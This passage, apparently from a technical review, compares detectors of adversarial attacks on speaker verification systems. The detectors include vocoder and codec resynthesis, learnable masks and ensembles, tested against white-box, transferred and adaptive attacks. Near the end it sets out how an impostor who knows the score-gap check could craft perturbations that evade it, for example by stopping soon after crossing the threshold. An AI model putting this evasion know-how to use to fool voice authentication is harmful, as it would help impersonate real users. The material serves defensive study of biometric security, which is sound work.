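These baselines were also fairly easy to beat. Adding faint random noise, which the 2021 experiment did not try for detection, later performed much better than they did. In tests by Wu, Kuo and colleagues, it came within about one percentage point of Parallel WaveGAN at a false positive rate of 0.1% and did slightly better at 0.01%, with 86.62% against 86.33%. The original experiment therefore shows that resynthesis with a vocoder works against this attack, but not that a vocoder is necessary.

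### A vocoder trained on other speech

The main vocoder was trained on VoxCeleb1, which was also the source of the test recordings. A deployed vocoder might not have this advantage. To see how much it mattered, Wu and colleagues trained a second vocoder with the same structure on a different dataset, Lrg.

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Neural Vocoding for Speech Generation*, assembled Lrg from several sources, including English audiobooks and readings of the Bible. It contains 38,139 utterances in six languages from more than 600 speakers. Much of it is people reading aloud, whereas VoxCeleb comes from videos of celebrities talking, with background noise.

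Wu and colleagues describe the second vocoder's detection rates as "very close" to the first's. They conclude in the body of the paper that the vocoder is "kind of dataset independent", and the abstract omits the "kind of". The rates are close at lenient settings. With a budget of 20 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate was 99.38% for the second vocoder and 99.76% for the first. They are not close with a budget of 5 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the second vocoder's rate was 53.18%, 15 percentage points below the first's 68.58%.

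The pattern is clearer in the misses. The vocoder trained on Lrg missed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many adversarial samples in each of the 16 combinations. Even at a budget of 20, where the difference seems negligible, misses rose from 0.24% to 0.62%.

Still, the second vocoder beat both versions of Griffin-Lim in every combination, so the method works without training the vocoder on matching speech, though less accurately. "Dataset-independent" therefore overstates the result. The test varied only the vocoder's training data and kept the same verifier and 37,720 trials, so it provides no evidence about other kinds of test speech.

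The experiment can't show which difference between the collections caused the loss. Listening tests by Hsu and colleagues suggest that language is an unlikely cause. Listeners rated speech from their Parallel WaveGAN, trained on Lrg, at 3.85 out of 5 for naturalness when the speakers were new to it and 3.97 when the language was new as well. A version trained on one English-speaking woman scored only 2.35 with new speakers of English. Variety of speakers thus mattered much more than variety of languages, and Lrg has plenty of speakers. Recording conditions remain a plausible cause, though naturalness to a listener is not the same as a stable verification score.

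### False alarms from noise

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged only 0.97% of recordings with added Gaussian noise, which suggests that it does not react to just any noise. If it did, it would often wrongly flag people calling from noisy places. But the result is weaker evidence if the noise was as faint as the adversarial perturbations. The test also covered only one kind of harmless disturbance, and an echoing room or a poor telephone line changes speech in less random ways.

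### One attack on one verifier

All of these results come from one attack algorithm against one verifier. The attacker had full access to the verifier, which is usually the worst case for a defender. In one respect, though, this attack was easier to detect, because the basic iterative method keeps pushing the score for as long as the budget allows, even after it crosses the acceptance threshold, and attacks that overshoot are the easiest to detect.

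The attack also did not account for the resynthesised copy, so the detection rates do not measure how well the check would work against an attacker who knows about it. Wu and colleagues left other attack algorithms and informed attackers to future work.

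## Comparisons with neural codecs and other resynthesis models

The 2021 experiment tested only one neural network, Parallel WaveGAN, so it didn't show whether another way of rebuilding the audio would work better. Chen, Du and colleagues ran 15 versions of six open-source neural codecs through much the same test, using the same attack algorithm, the VoxCeleb1 trials and a verifier with the same EER of 2.88% on clean speech. The best codec clearly beat the vocoder, but most of the 15 did not.

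### How residual vector quantisation works

A vocoder rebuilds speech from the mel-spectrogram alone, whereas a codec's bottleneck is the chain of codebooks described earlier, a design known as residual vector quantisation. From each codebook, the codec selects the entry nearest to the remainder left by the earlier ones, and it stores only the indices of the selected entries in the compressed file.

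In an invented example of what can happen to a perturbation, the encoder outputs a single number instead of a vector. It outputs 0.97 for the clean recording and 0.98 for the adversarial sample.

| Codebook entries | Clean: choice | Clean: remainder | Adversarial: choice | Adversarial: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
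| −0.05, 0, 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

With two codebooks, both inputs come out as 1.00 and the perturbation is gone. With three, the clean input comes out as 0.95 and the adversarial one as 1.00, so a difference of 0.01 has grown to 0.05. A quantiser either erases a perturbation or replaces it with a jump, whereas a filter shrinks it smoothly. Erasing the perturbation can spoil an attack, and so can a jump, because an attacker who ignored the codec had no control over the jump's direction.

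The number of codebooks determines the bitrate. The Descript codec at 6 kilobits per second has 12 codebooks, so each uses 500 bits per second. If each codebook has 1,024 entries, picking one takes 10 bits, which allows 50 frames per second. The codec would then represent a second of speech with 600 choices from fixed lists, whereas the mel-spectrogram that Wu and colleagues used has 6,400 continuous values per second.

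### Fifteen codecs against the same attack

At a budget of 5 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the Descript codec detected 83.29% of adversarial samples, the best version of FunCodec 76.40%, and the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder 68.58%. The Descript codec therefore missed about half as many attacks as the vocoder. Its true lead is arguably larger than this difference, because the vocoder had trained on VoxCeleb1 and the codecs were ready-made models. The vocoder that Wu and colleagues trained on other speech detected only 53.18% under the same conditions.

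Other codecs did much worse, as the detection rates at a budget of 10 show.

| Model | Kilobits per second | Codebooks | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descript codec, 16 kHz | 6 | 12 | 99.02% | 95.73% |
| Descript codec, 24 kHz | 24 | 32 | 98.10% | 95.84% |
| Descript codec, 44.1 kHz | 8 | 9 | 98.19% | 91.82% |
| FunCodec, best version | 16 | 32 | 98.08% | 92.39% |
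| FunCodec, weakest version | 16 | 32 | 95.60% | 78.34% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 | 8 | 92.75% | 75.96% |
| AcademiCodec, 24 kHz | 3 | 4 | 83.32% | 53.40% |
| AudioDec | 6.4 | 8 | 82.41% | 53.26% |
| EnCodec | 1.5 | 2 | 48.52% | 14.87% |
| Parallel WaveGAN, trained on VoxCeleb1 | n/a | n/a | 97.30% | 88.60% |

At the 0.1% rate, only five of the 15 codecs beat Parallel WaveGAN: the three Descript models and two versions of FunCodec. The results support using the Descript codec but not codecs in general.

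Elsewhere, Chen, Du and colleagues give 95.23% instead of 95.73% for the 16 kHz Descript codec under what seem to be identical conditions. The other figures for this codec at a budget of 10 agree between the two tables. Since 95.23% is also FunCodec's detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.5%, a copying error is likely. Using the lower figure would only slightly widen the 24 kHz model's tiny lead.

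They also report a p-value of about $10^{-114}$ for the Descript codec's advantage over Parallel WaveGAN at a budget of 15. The calculation presumably treats the 37,720 trials as independent, which they are not. The advantage is real on this test set, but the tiny p-value does not make it more likely to hold for another verifier or attack.

Bitrate explains part of the spread. EnCodec and AcademiCodec had the fewest bits to work with and were among the worst. But AudioDec had slightly more bits than the 16 kHz Descript codec and detected barely half of the attacks at the stricter setting. The versions of FunCodec allow a closer comparison:

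- Two versions had the same design and bitrate but different training speech. The one trained on English audiobooks detected 78.34% of the attacks, and the one trained on Chinese and English speech 86.36%.
- Halving the bitrate of these two versions did no harm. The detection rates were then 78.69% and 89.88%.
- A different network design, with the same audiobooks and the same 16 kilobits per second, reached 92.39%.

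A codec apparently needs enough bits to preserve the speaker's voice, but beyond that point its design and training matter more than its bitrate. This fits the earlier score-gap analysis, in which large gaps on genuine samples raise the detection threshold.

In the plotted distributions for the 16 kHz Descript codec and the best FunCodec, the gaps of genuine samples cluster near zero, and those of adversarial samples form a separate peak. For EnCodec, the two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates genuine from adversarial samples well.

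Chen, Du and colleagues put the peak of the adversarial gaps in these plots at around 0.3 for the Descript codec and 0.4 for FunCodec. This is puzzling because a larger gap should mean that resynthesis undid more of the attack, yet the Descript codec undid more. The verifier's EER was 29.31% when it scored only the Descript codec's copies, compared with 50.97% for FunCodec's copies. Either the peaks are a poor guide to the averages, or the text swaps the two peak values.

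### Two very different results for EnCodec

EnCodec's detection rate of 14.87% seems inconsistent with another row in the same paper, where the rate is 90.71% at a budget of 15 and the same false positive rate. The louder attack can't explain the gap, because going from a budget of 10 to 15 raised the detection rates of the Descript codec, FunCodec and Parallel WaveGAN by only about three to five percentage points. A difference in verifiers is also an unlikely cause, since both had an EER of 2.88% on clean speech.

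The 90.71% comes from an earlier experiment and exactly matches the result that Wu, Kuo and colleagues reported for EnCodec in 2023. They do not state the bitrate, and EnCodec can run at many. Prescott and colleagues ran it with 2 to 32 codebooks, or 1.5 to 24 kilobits per second, and Chen, Du and colleagues tested only the lowest of these settings. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 experiment used a higher bitrate, though neither that team nor Chen, Du and colleagues compared two settings of EnCodec.

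EnCodec's last place among the 15 codecs probably reflects the two-codebook setting, and the speech recognition results offer some support for this. With six codebooks, or 4.5 kilobits per second, EnCodec protected the Whisper recogniser about as well as the Descript codec did at the same bitrate. The word error rates under attack were 10.53% with EnCodec and 11.07% with Descript, down from 38.46% without a codec.

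The speech-recognition results also confirm that bitrate alone doesn't determine recognition accuracy. Opus, a conventional codec common in internet calls, left a word error rate of 19.22% at the same 4.5 kilobits per second.

### HiFi-GAN and the ensemble

HiFi-GAN is another vocoder that works from a mel-spectrogram. Wu, Kuo and colleagues tested it alongside Parallel WaveGAN and EnCodec, and then combined all three with added Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 20 and 25 decibels. (Chen, Du and colleagues list this combination as "Generation+Gaussian". It has nothing to do with the Gaussian filter in the 2021 experiment, which smooths the waveform.)

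The table gives detection rates at a budget of 15. The Descript codec's figures come from the later study.

| Method | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 94.48% | 79.42% | 54.13% |
| EnCodec | 95.90% | 90.71% | 83.32% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 97.51% | 94.07% | 86.33% |
| Ensemble of these three | 97.62% | 94.71% | 89.42% |
| Ensemble of three noise levels | 96.84% | 93.21% | 88.10% |
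| Ensemble of all six | 98.63% | 97.13% | 95.15% |
| Descript codec alone | 99.32% | 98.29% | not reported |

HiFi-GAN was only three percentage points behind Parallel WaveGAN at the most lenient setting, but 32 points behind at the strictest. A small share of genuine recordings must have had very large gaps with HiFi-GAN, because those recordings set the threshold when the false positive rate is low. The cause could be the training data instead of the network. Training Parallel WaveGAN on different speech reduced detection by up to 15 points in the 2021 experiment, and the 2023 study doesn't report HiFi-GAN's training data.

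To combine the methods, the ensemble makes six altered copies of each recording and measures six score gaps, $D = (d^1, \dots, d^6)$. It doesn't average them. Instead, Wu, Kuo and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the gaps of genuine samples. Such a model describes a cloud of points as a weighted sum of $M$ bell-shaped clusters:

$$g(D) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m \, \mathcal{N}(D;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

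Here $\pi_m$ is the weight of a cluster, $\mu_m$ its centre and $\Sigma_m$ its spread. The value $g(D)$ is high if a recording's six gaps look like those of genuine speech. The system flags the recording if $g(D)$ falls below a threshold, which again depends only on genuine samples.

This helps most at low false positive rates. A benign recording that HiFi-GAN copies badly may barely change in score under Parallel WaveGAN or added noise, whereas an adversarial sample's score tends to shift under all six. The mixture model can learn that one large gap sometimes occurs in benign recordings but six moderate gaps together suggest an attack. A separate threshold on each gap would miss this pattern.

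At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the full ensemble let 2.15% of impersonation attempts past both the detector and the verifier, compared with 13.19% for Parallel WaveGAN alone. But this false positive rate allows only about four false alarms among the 37,720 genuine trials, so the exact figures depend on very few recordings.

Chen, Du and colleagues write that the Descript codec beats the ensemble "by a large margin", which is 0.69 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1% and 1.16 points at 0.1%. The margin looks better in terms of missed attacks, which fall from 2.87% with the ensemble to 1.71% with the codec at the 0.1% rate. The codec also needs one resynthesis and two verification scores, while the ensemble needs six altered copies and seven scores. But Chen, Du and colleagues give no result at 0.01%, where the ensemble gained most over single methods, and neither study put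 the Descript codec into an ensemble.

### Faithful copies and clean copies

Both teams plotted the verifier's EER on resynthesised genuine speech against its EER on resynthesised adversarial speech, and no method kept both low. Bai and colleagues report recent numbers for ECAPA-TDNN, a stronger verifier, under a 50-step projected gradient descent attack. The last column shows the detection rate when the score-gap check uses a copy made by the same method.

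| Method | EER, genuine speech | EER, under attack | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 75.75% | n/a |
| Descript codec | 1.70% | 16.45% | not reported |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 8.65% | 95.95% |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.25% | not reported |
| Gaussian noise, 0.005 | 2.20% | 3.80% | not reported |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.35% | 94.55% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.55% | 94.75% |
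| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 3.55% | 96.60% |

The three codecs show the expected tradeoff: the Descript codec changes genuine speech least but leaves the most of the attack, while AcademiCodec does the reverse. This tradeoff doesn't always hold, however. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 does better than SpeechTokenizer on both kinds of speech, and raising the noise to 0.02 makes both EERs worse than at 0.01. Noise also makes the copy sound rough, which matters if someone will listen to the purified recording, but not for a detector, which discards the copy after scoring it.

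AudioPure adds noise and then has a diffusion model remove it. When Bai and colleagues skipped the removal, the EERs were 2.80% on genuine speech and 4.05% under a related attack, compared with 2.90% and 3.85% for the full procedure, so the added noise accounted for nearly all of the effect. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared processed recordings with the originals and found that methods with no knowledge of the attack reduced its effect on speaker recognition but did not restore the original speech. Only a network trained jointly with the one that generated the perturbations came close to restoring it. Both results fit the earlier explanation that many methods disrupt the perturbation without removing it.

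### Why the best purifier need not be the best detector

A purifier has to restore the right order between the scores of real speakers and impostors, so a few badly copied genuine recordings hardly affect its EER. In a detector, those few recordings determine the threshold, and every attack whose gap falls below it goes undetected.

One resynthesis method can be better than another at purification but worse at detection. Suppose an attack raises a score by 0.25. Method A removes the whole gain, but 1% of genuine recordings have a gap above 0.30. A false positive rate of 1% therefore requires a threshold of 0.30, and the detector misses the attack. Method B removes only 0.17 of the gain, but only 1% of genuine recordings have a gap above 0.10. With a threshold of 0.10, the detector catches the attack at the same false positive rate.

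In the tests by Bai and colleagues, a method's EER under attack did not determine how many attacks it detected. SpeechTokenizer left an EER of 8.65% under attack, more than twice that of Gaussian noise of 0.01, yet it detected more attacks. At a budget of 15, copies from FunCodec and Parallel WaveGAN gave the verifier EERs of 66.16% and 65.75% under attack, and their EERs on genuine speech were also nearly equal. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, FunCodec missed 3.99% of attacks and Parallel WaveGAN missed 6.11%.

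### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The detector in *MDD* keeps the vocoder but adds a diffusion model before it. The system hides patches of the mel-spectrogram and adds noise, then the diffusion model reconstructs the spectrogram using a transcript. HiFi-GAN then generates the audio for the second score. Against 1,000 adversarial samples made with projected gradient descent, the best version hid 10% of the spectrogram and detected 96.9% of the samples at a false positive rate of 5%. The detection rate was 95.0% with nothing hidden and 76.3% with half the spectrogram hidden.

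Hiding the entire spectrogram still gave 47.6%, even though the verifier's EER on genuine copies was 49.4%, no better than chance. Since the verifier can get practically no speaker information from such a copy, the score gap must depend mostly on how extreme the original's score was. Any score-gap detector may therefore be partly detecting attacks that push the score further than they need to.

*MDD* also reports much weaker results for codecs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Descript codec detected 65.8% of adversarial samples, SpeechTokenizer 59.9% and AcademiCodec 45.4%. But *MDD* retrained these codecs under the same conditions as its diffusion model, with 10,000 training steps, four recordings at a time, on a fairly small collection of audiobooks. Its own system, however, uses ready-made models for the vocoder and the transcripts. The retrained codecs damaged genuine speech so badly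 that the verifier's EER rose from 1.4% to between 33.0% and 51.4%. Bai and colleagues later measured EERs of 1.70% to 5.35% with ready-made versions of the same three codecs and the same type of verifier. The comparison therefore shows that codecs need extensive training, but doesn't show that well-trained codecs are poor detectors.

PnP-Diff, the method Bai and colleagues propose, had the highest detection rate in the 2026 tests, at 96.60%. It uses a network to predict noise suited to each recording and mixes that noise in instead of resynthesizing the speech. They trained the network on adversarial samples from a 50-step projected gradient descent attack on ECAPA-TDNN, then tested detection with the same attack on the same verifier. SpeechTokenizer came within 0.65 percentage points without the advantage of training on that attack. All eight methods they tested themselves scored between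 93.40% and 96.60%, so the choice of method made little difference under this attack. They did not test the Descript codec as a detector.

SpeechTokenizer's detection rate depends heavily on the experiment. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.95% of attacks in the 2026 tests and 86.74% in those of Chen, Du and colleagues at a budget of 10. After it was retrained for *MDD*, it caught only 59.9%, even at a false positive rate of 5%.

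## A benchmark across attack types, strengths and speaker models

Every detection rate given so far for the Parallel WaveGAN check comes from one attack algorithm and one kind of verifier. The most detailed test by other researchers is in the LMD paper, which Chen, Wang and colleagues released in 2022 and revised in 2023. They compared the vocoder with their own detector and several simpler ones on two verifiers, using three attack algorithms at six strengths each. The vocoder detected attacks well when the attacker had the verifier's gradients, but it did little better than guessing when the attacks were computed on a different verifier.

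### The set-up

The two verifiers, ECAPA-TDNN and Fast-ResNet34, differ in network design and training objective. Their EERs on clean speech were 1.25% and 1.97%, respectively. The team drew 1,000 trials at random from the VoxCeleb1 test set, half for evasion attacks and half for impersonation.

The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent ran for 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps, and the budget grew with the number of steps. At five steps, the basic iterative method therefore matches the weakest attack in the 2021 experiment, which had a budget of 5. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, strength was the margin by which the score had to cross the acceptance threshold, from 0 to 0.5. The team used every attack both on the verifier it was computed for (white-box) and on the other verifier (transferred).

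This test is stricter than the original in two ways. The attacker computed each perturbation against one enrolment recording, but the team scored it against a different recording of the same speaker, because a real attacker would rarely have the recording a bank stored. The team also added white noise to the genuine recordings, at the same signal-to-noise ratio as the perturbations, so a detector could not succeed merely by reacting to added noise.

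### A detector that learns what to delete

The learnable mask detector (LMD) measures the score gap after deleting parts of the recording's spectrogram, which here keeps both magnitude and phase. A neural network gives every cell of the spectrogram a mask value $M$ between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). The system multiplies the spectrogram by the mask, turns the result back into a waveform and scores it.

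The network trains on genuine speech only, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert M \rVert_1 + \lambda_s \max\left(0, |s - \hat{s}| - 0.05\right) + \lambda_b \lVert M \odot (1 - M) \rVert_2^2$$

where $s$ and $\hat{s}$ are the scores before and after masking. The sum of the mask values, $\lVert M \rVert_1$, falls as the network deletes more. The middle term penalises any deletion that moves a genuine score by more than 0.05. The last term pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, and Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a version with it ($\lambda_b = 15$, a nearly binary mask) and one without it ($\lambda_b = 0$, a graded mask). Both versions learned to delete mostly the quiet parts of the spectrogram.

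Training improved the detector less than one might expect. Before training, when the mask was essentially random, the detector's EER was already about 16% on a mixture of attacks from the basic iterative method. After 20,000 training steps, it settled between 5% and 8%. The random mask's performance is more evidence that computed perturbations are fragile, as the results for added noise suggested.

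### White-box attacks, weak and strong

The table shows the detector's EER on ECAPA-TDNN under the basic iterative method.

| Detector | 5 steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | 11.50% | 4.30% | 1.70% | 1.30% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Griffin-Lim from mel-spectrogram | 28.00% | 14.00% | 5.60% | 2.50% | 2.20% | 2.80% |
| Griffin-Lim from full spectrum | 20.80% | 9.80% | 3.90% | 2.20% | 2.10% | 2.90% |
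| LMD, nearly binary mask | 16.10% | 6.70% | 2.30% | 0.80% | 0.90% | 1.20% |
| LMD, graded mask | 7.70% | 3.60% | 3.00% | 4.10% | 4.60% | 6.70% |

Weak attacks were harder to detect, as the earlier analysis of the gap predicts. Their gain $g$ is so small that, even if resynthesis removes all of it, the gap may be no larger than the ordinary shift $b$ of many genuine recordings. Some weak attacks also fail. When Chen, Wang and colleagues excluded the failed attacks, the vocoder's EER at 10 steps fell from 4.30% to 2.48%, so failures explain much, but not all, of the difficulty.

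The effect of overshooting is clearest in the Carlini and Wagner attack. With a margin of 0, the vocoder's EER was 11.60% on ECAPA-TDNN and 17.70% on Fast-ResNet34. With a margin of 0.5, it was 0.30% and 1.60%. So an attacker can become harder to detect by stopping early, without knowing anything about the detector. But stopping early also makes the attack less reliable, since a perturbation that barely works against one enrolment recording may fail against another.

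The vocoder's EER rose slightly beyond 50 steps. When the attacks were louder, the genuine recordings also had louder noise, which probably widened their gaps. The surviving gain $h$ may have grown too.

The choice of attack algorithm affected detection much less than attack strength did. With five-step attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, the vocoder test had an EER of 12.50% for projected gradient descent and 11.50% for the basic iterative method. Similar performance across algorithms is the practical benefit of a test that needs no examples of attacks, although the three algorithms are closely related and all follow the verifier's gradient.

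Detectors trained on attacks can also generalise to some extent to attack types left out of training. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on attacks against four speaker models, leaving out one attack type at a time. On the missing type, the classifier's EER was between 4.46% and 9.50% for three of the four types, but 14.68% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Two of the four types were versions of projected gradient descent, so leaving out one of them was an easier test because the other remained in the training data. These EERs aren't comparable with those in the table, since this classifier was given only successful attacks on speaker identification.

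### Does the mask beat the vocoder?

Chen, Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that LMD outperforms five baselines, including the vocoder. Their white-box results cover 36 combinations of two verifiers, three algorithms and six strengths. At least one version of LMD had a lower EER than the vocoder in 22 of them, but the version with a nearly binary mask did so in only 11 and the version with a graded mask in 12. The two versions beat the vocoder in mostly different conditions, and an operator would have to choose one before knowing how strong the attack will be.

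The graded mask did best against the weakest attacks and badly against strong ones. A purification test from the same paper suggests that the mask leaves nearly all of a strong attack in place, so there is little score difference to detect. Under 200 steps of the basic iterative method, ECAPA-TDNN's EER was 100% on the unprocessed audio. When only the masked copy was scored, the EER was 97.60% with the graded mask and 30.00% with the nearly binary one, compared with 70.80% for the vocoder's copy.

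The results at fixed false positive rates favour the vocoder. These detection rates pool all six strengths of the basic iterative method.

| Verifier and detector | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, Parallel WaveGAN | 95.98% | 93.15% | 92.02% | 88.80% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, LMD with nearly binary mask | 93.92% | 91.07% | 89.97% | 88.37% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, LMD with graded mask | 94.85% | 90.72% | 89.20% | 82.35% |
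| Fast-ResNet34, Parallel WaveGAN | 95.25% | 91.05% | 89.05% | 85.67% |
| Fast-ResNet34, LMD with nearly binary mask | 93.38% | 89.50% | 88.67% | 84.07% |
| Fast-ResNet34, LMD with graded mask | 89.28% | 82.03% | 79.68% | 72.17% |

The vocoder led in all eight combinations of verifier and false positive rate, in most cases by about two percentage points over the nearly binary mask. At the 0.1% rate on ECAPA-TDNN, the lead was 0.43 points, or about 26 of 6,000 adversarial samples, which is too few to rank the two methods. In its conclusion, the paper describes LMD's performance as "comparable" to the baselines, which is more cautious than the abstract and fairer, at least for an operator who has to keep false alarms rare.

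### Transferred attacks

When the team computed the perturbation on one verifier and used it against the other, the vocoder's EER ranged from 41.10% to 51.60% across all 36 conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other detectors also did poorly, and the lowest EER in any condition was 36.00%, with the graded mask.

Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to failed attacks. At most 23% of transferred attacks fooled the target verifier with the basic iterative method, 20% with projected gradient descent and 7% with the Carlini and Wagner attack. A failed perturbation barely changes the score, so resynthesis has almost no change to reverse. Missing such a sample is harmless because the verifier still makes the right decision.

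If failed transfers were the only reason detection was hard, removing them should make it easy. The team therefore repeated the analysis with successful transfers only. The table gives the detectors' EERs on ECAPA-TDNN for 20 steps of the basic iterative method.

| Detector | All transfers | Successful transfers only |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | 47.30% | 42.00% |
| LMD, nearly binary mask | 47.60% | 32.00% |
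| LMD, graded mask | 40.00% | 22.00% |

Removing the failures helped LMD a great deal but barely helped the vocoder check. At this strength, the vocoder check hardly separates successful transfers from genuine speech.

The sample is small, though. All three EERs on successful transfers are multiples of 2%, as 50 samples would produce. The verifier also makes mistakes without any attack, about 12 in 1,000 trials at an EER of 1.25%. If the analysis counted those trials as successful attacks, a sizeable share of the 50 had little gain to detect.

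Since successful transfers cross the threshold only slightly, a small $g$ may be the main problem. A large $h$ could add to it, because a perturbation that works on a different network might also survive resynthesis better than one tuned to a single network. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not measure $g$ and $h$ separately.

Transfers may be a bigger threat than these low success rates suggest, because later attacks transferred far better. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of impersonation attacks on four speaker models. They allowed changes of up to 0.01 on the −1 to 1 scale, or 328 as 16-bit integers. The limit for the basic iterative method in the 2022 benchmark was at most 200. Perturbations computed on three of the models at once fooled the fourth in 66.7% to 88.9% of attempts.

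Wang and colleagues then ran the Parallel WaveGAN check on this collection with a ResNet verifier. The check had an EER of 19.8%. At a threshold set on separate validation data, it missed 30.0% of the adversarial samples and wrongly flagged 12.1% of genuine recordings. The false alarm rate was 5.2% for audiobooks and 17.3% for recordings from VoxCeleb2. Wang and colleagues' own detector, a classifier that learns the characteristics of genuine speech and uses no verification scores, had an EER of 11.2%.

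They blame the misses on transferred attacks, whose scores change less under resynthesis. That fits the 2022 benchmark, but their test pooled several kinds of attack and can't isolate the cause:

- Their attack algorithm stops as soon as the verifier accepts the recording, so even white-box attacks barely cross the threshold.
- They had played more than nine tenths of the samples in the collection through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them.
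- The collection appears to include failed attempts, so some of the missed samples were harmless.

Attackers without gradients can also query the target, but the 2022 benchmark did not cover query attacks. Bai and colleagues ran one such attack, FAKEBOB, against ECAPA-TDNN, and it succeeded in 76.60% of attempts. When the verifier scored only a copy of the audio resynthesized by a neural codec, the success rate fell to between 2.40% and 5.67%, depending on the codec. Resynthesis therefore moved most of these scores back below the threshold. Bai and colleagues did not measure detection under this attack, so it is unknown whether the scores moved far enough for a detector to detect the attack.

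### Other noise and calibrated scores

White noise is unusual in real recordings, so Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried adding everyday sounds, music and other people's speech to genuine samples. They used the 200-step basic iterative method for the attack and again matched the noise to the attack's level. On ECAPA-TDNN, the vocoder's EER was 2.00% with white noise, 1.90% with everyday sounds and 1.80% with speech or music. On Fast-ResNet34, it stayed between 2.00% and 2.40%.

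The type of noise evidently makes little difference at this level. But the noise was as faint as an adversarial perturbation, much quieter than a busy street or a radio in the room. The attack was also one of the strongest in the benchmark, so it was among the easiest to detect.

Deployed verifiers often calibrate their scores, which means converting a raw cosine into a measure of how strongly the evidence favours the claimed speaker. Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the 50-step basic iterative attack on a calibrated version of ECAPA-TDNN. The vocoder's EER was 1.30%, exactly as before. The reason is simple algebra. Calibration of this kind multiplies each score by a positive constant $a$ and adds another constant $c$, so the new gap is

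$$|(as + c) - (a\hat{s} + c)| = a\,|s - \hat{s}|$$

Every score gap grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the gaps keep their order and the operator only has to rescale the detection threshold. This would not hold if the system converted the scores to probabilities before taking the difference, because that conversion squeezes together scores near either extreme and could make two very confident scores look almost equal.

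Calibration lowered the attack's success rate from 95.80% to 79.50%. The drop came from a different acceptance threshold, not from the detector.

### Newer speaker models

ECAPA-TDNN dates from 2020 and is still the speaker model usually tested. The score-gap experiments in *MDD* and by Bai and colleagues both used it. We found no test from 2025 or 2026 of the plain vocoder check on a newer generation of speaker models.

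Bai and colleagues also attacked three other verifiers, CAM++, ResNet and SimAMResNet. All three had lower EERs on clean speech than ECAPA-TDNN, and SimAMResNet had the lowest at 0.20%. This accuracy gave little protection, since 200 attack steps raised the EERs of all four verifiers to around 80% in most cases. The noise that Bai and colleagues trained on attacks against ECAPA-TDNN reduced the other three verifiers' EERs under a 50-step attack to 2.90% or less. Perturbations aimed at these models are therefore fragile too, which gives some reason to expect a usable score gap. However, Bai and colleagues used the three models only to test purification and did not report the size of the gaps.

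## Attacks that take the score gap into account

The detection rates so far were measured against attackers who ignored the resynthesised copy. An attacker who knows about the check can look for a perturbation that changes both scores together. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the stated limits on the attacker. It argues that researchers need to attempt such an attack on any proposed defence.

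### What an impersonator has to achieve

Suppose the verifier accepts any score above $\eta$ and the detector flags any gap above $\tau$. An impostor with a recording $x$ and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ needs a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad |f(x+\delta) - f(R(x+\delta))| \le \tau$$

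Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any amplitude value. The attack succeeds if the solution scores above $\eta$. Without the second constraint, this is the ordinary attack. With it, the copy can score at most $\tau$ below the original, so the copy has to score above $\eta - \tau$ and the perturbation has to keep working after resynthesis. (In the earlier notation, $h$ must come within $\tau$ of $b + g$.)

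In the invented example used earlier, the impostor's clean recording scored 0.10 and its copy 0.08, the acceptance threshold was 0.30 and the detection threshold 0.08. An impostor who knows about the test has to raise the original's score above 0.30 and the copy's above 0.22. If the original's score rises to 0.70, the copy's has to reach 0.62, so the attacker benefits from stopping soon after crossing the acceptance threshold. Raising the detection threshold $\tau$ to reduce false alarms for honest users also lets the attacker leave a larger gap between the two scores without being detected.

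A stricter system could accept a claim only if the copy passes as well, which adds the constraint

$$f(R(x+\delta)) > \eta$$

In the example, this raises the lowest useful score for the copy from 0.22 to 0.30. The increase is never more than $\tau$, so the rule helps mainly against attacks that barely work. The attack that stopped at 0.32 got past the detector, but its copy scored 0.245 and would fail the new rule. But the system also rejects real users whose copies fall just short. The new rule can't replace the gap check, since an original at 0.90 and a copy at 0.35 would both pass.

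Evasion is simpler. The system rejects any speaker the detector flags, so an attacker who only wants to lock out a real user doesn't need to get past the detector.

### An attack on the resynthesised score

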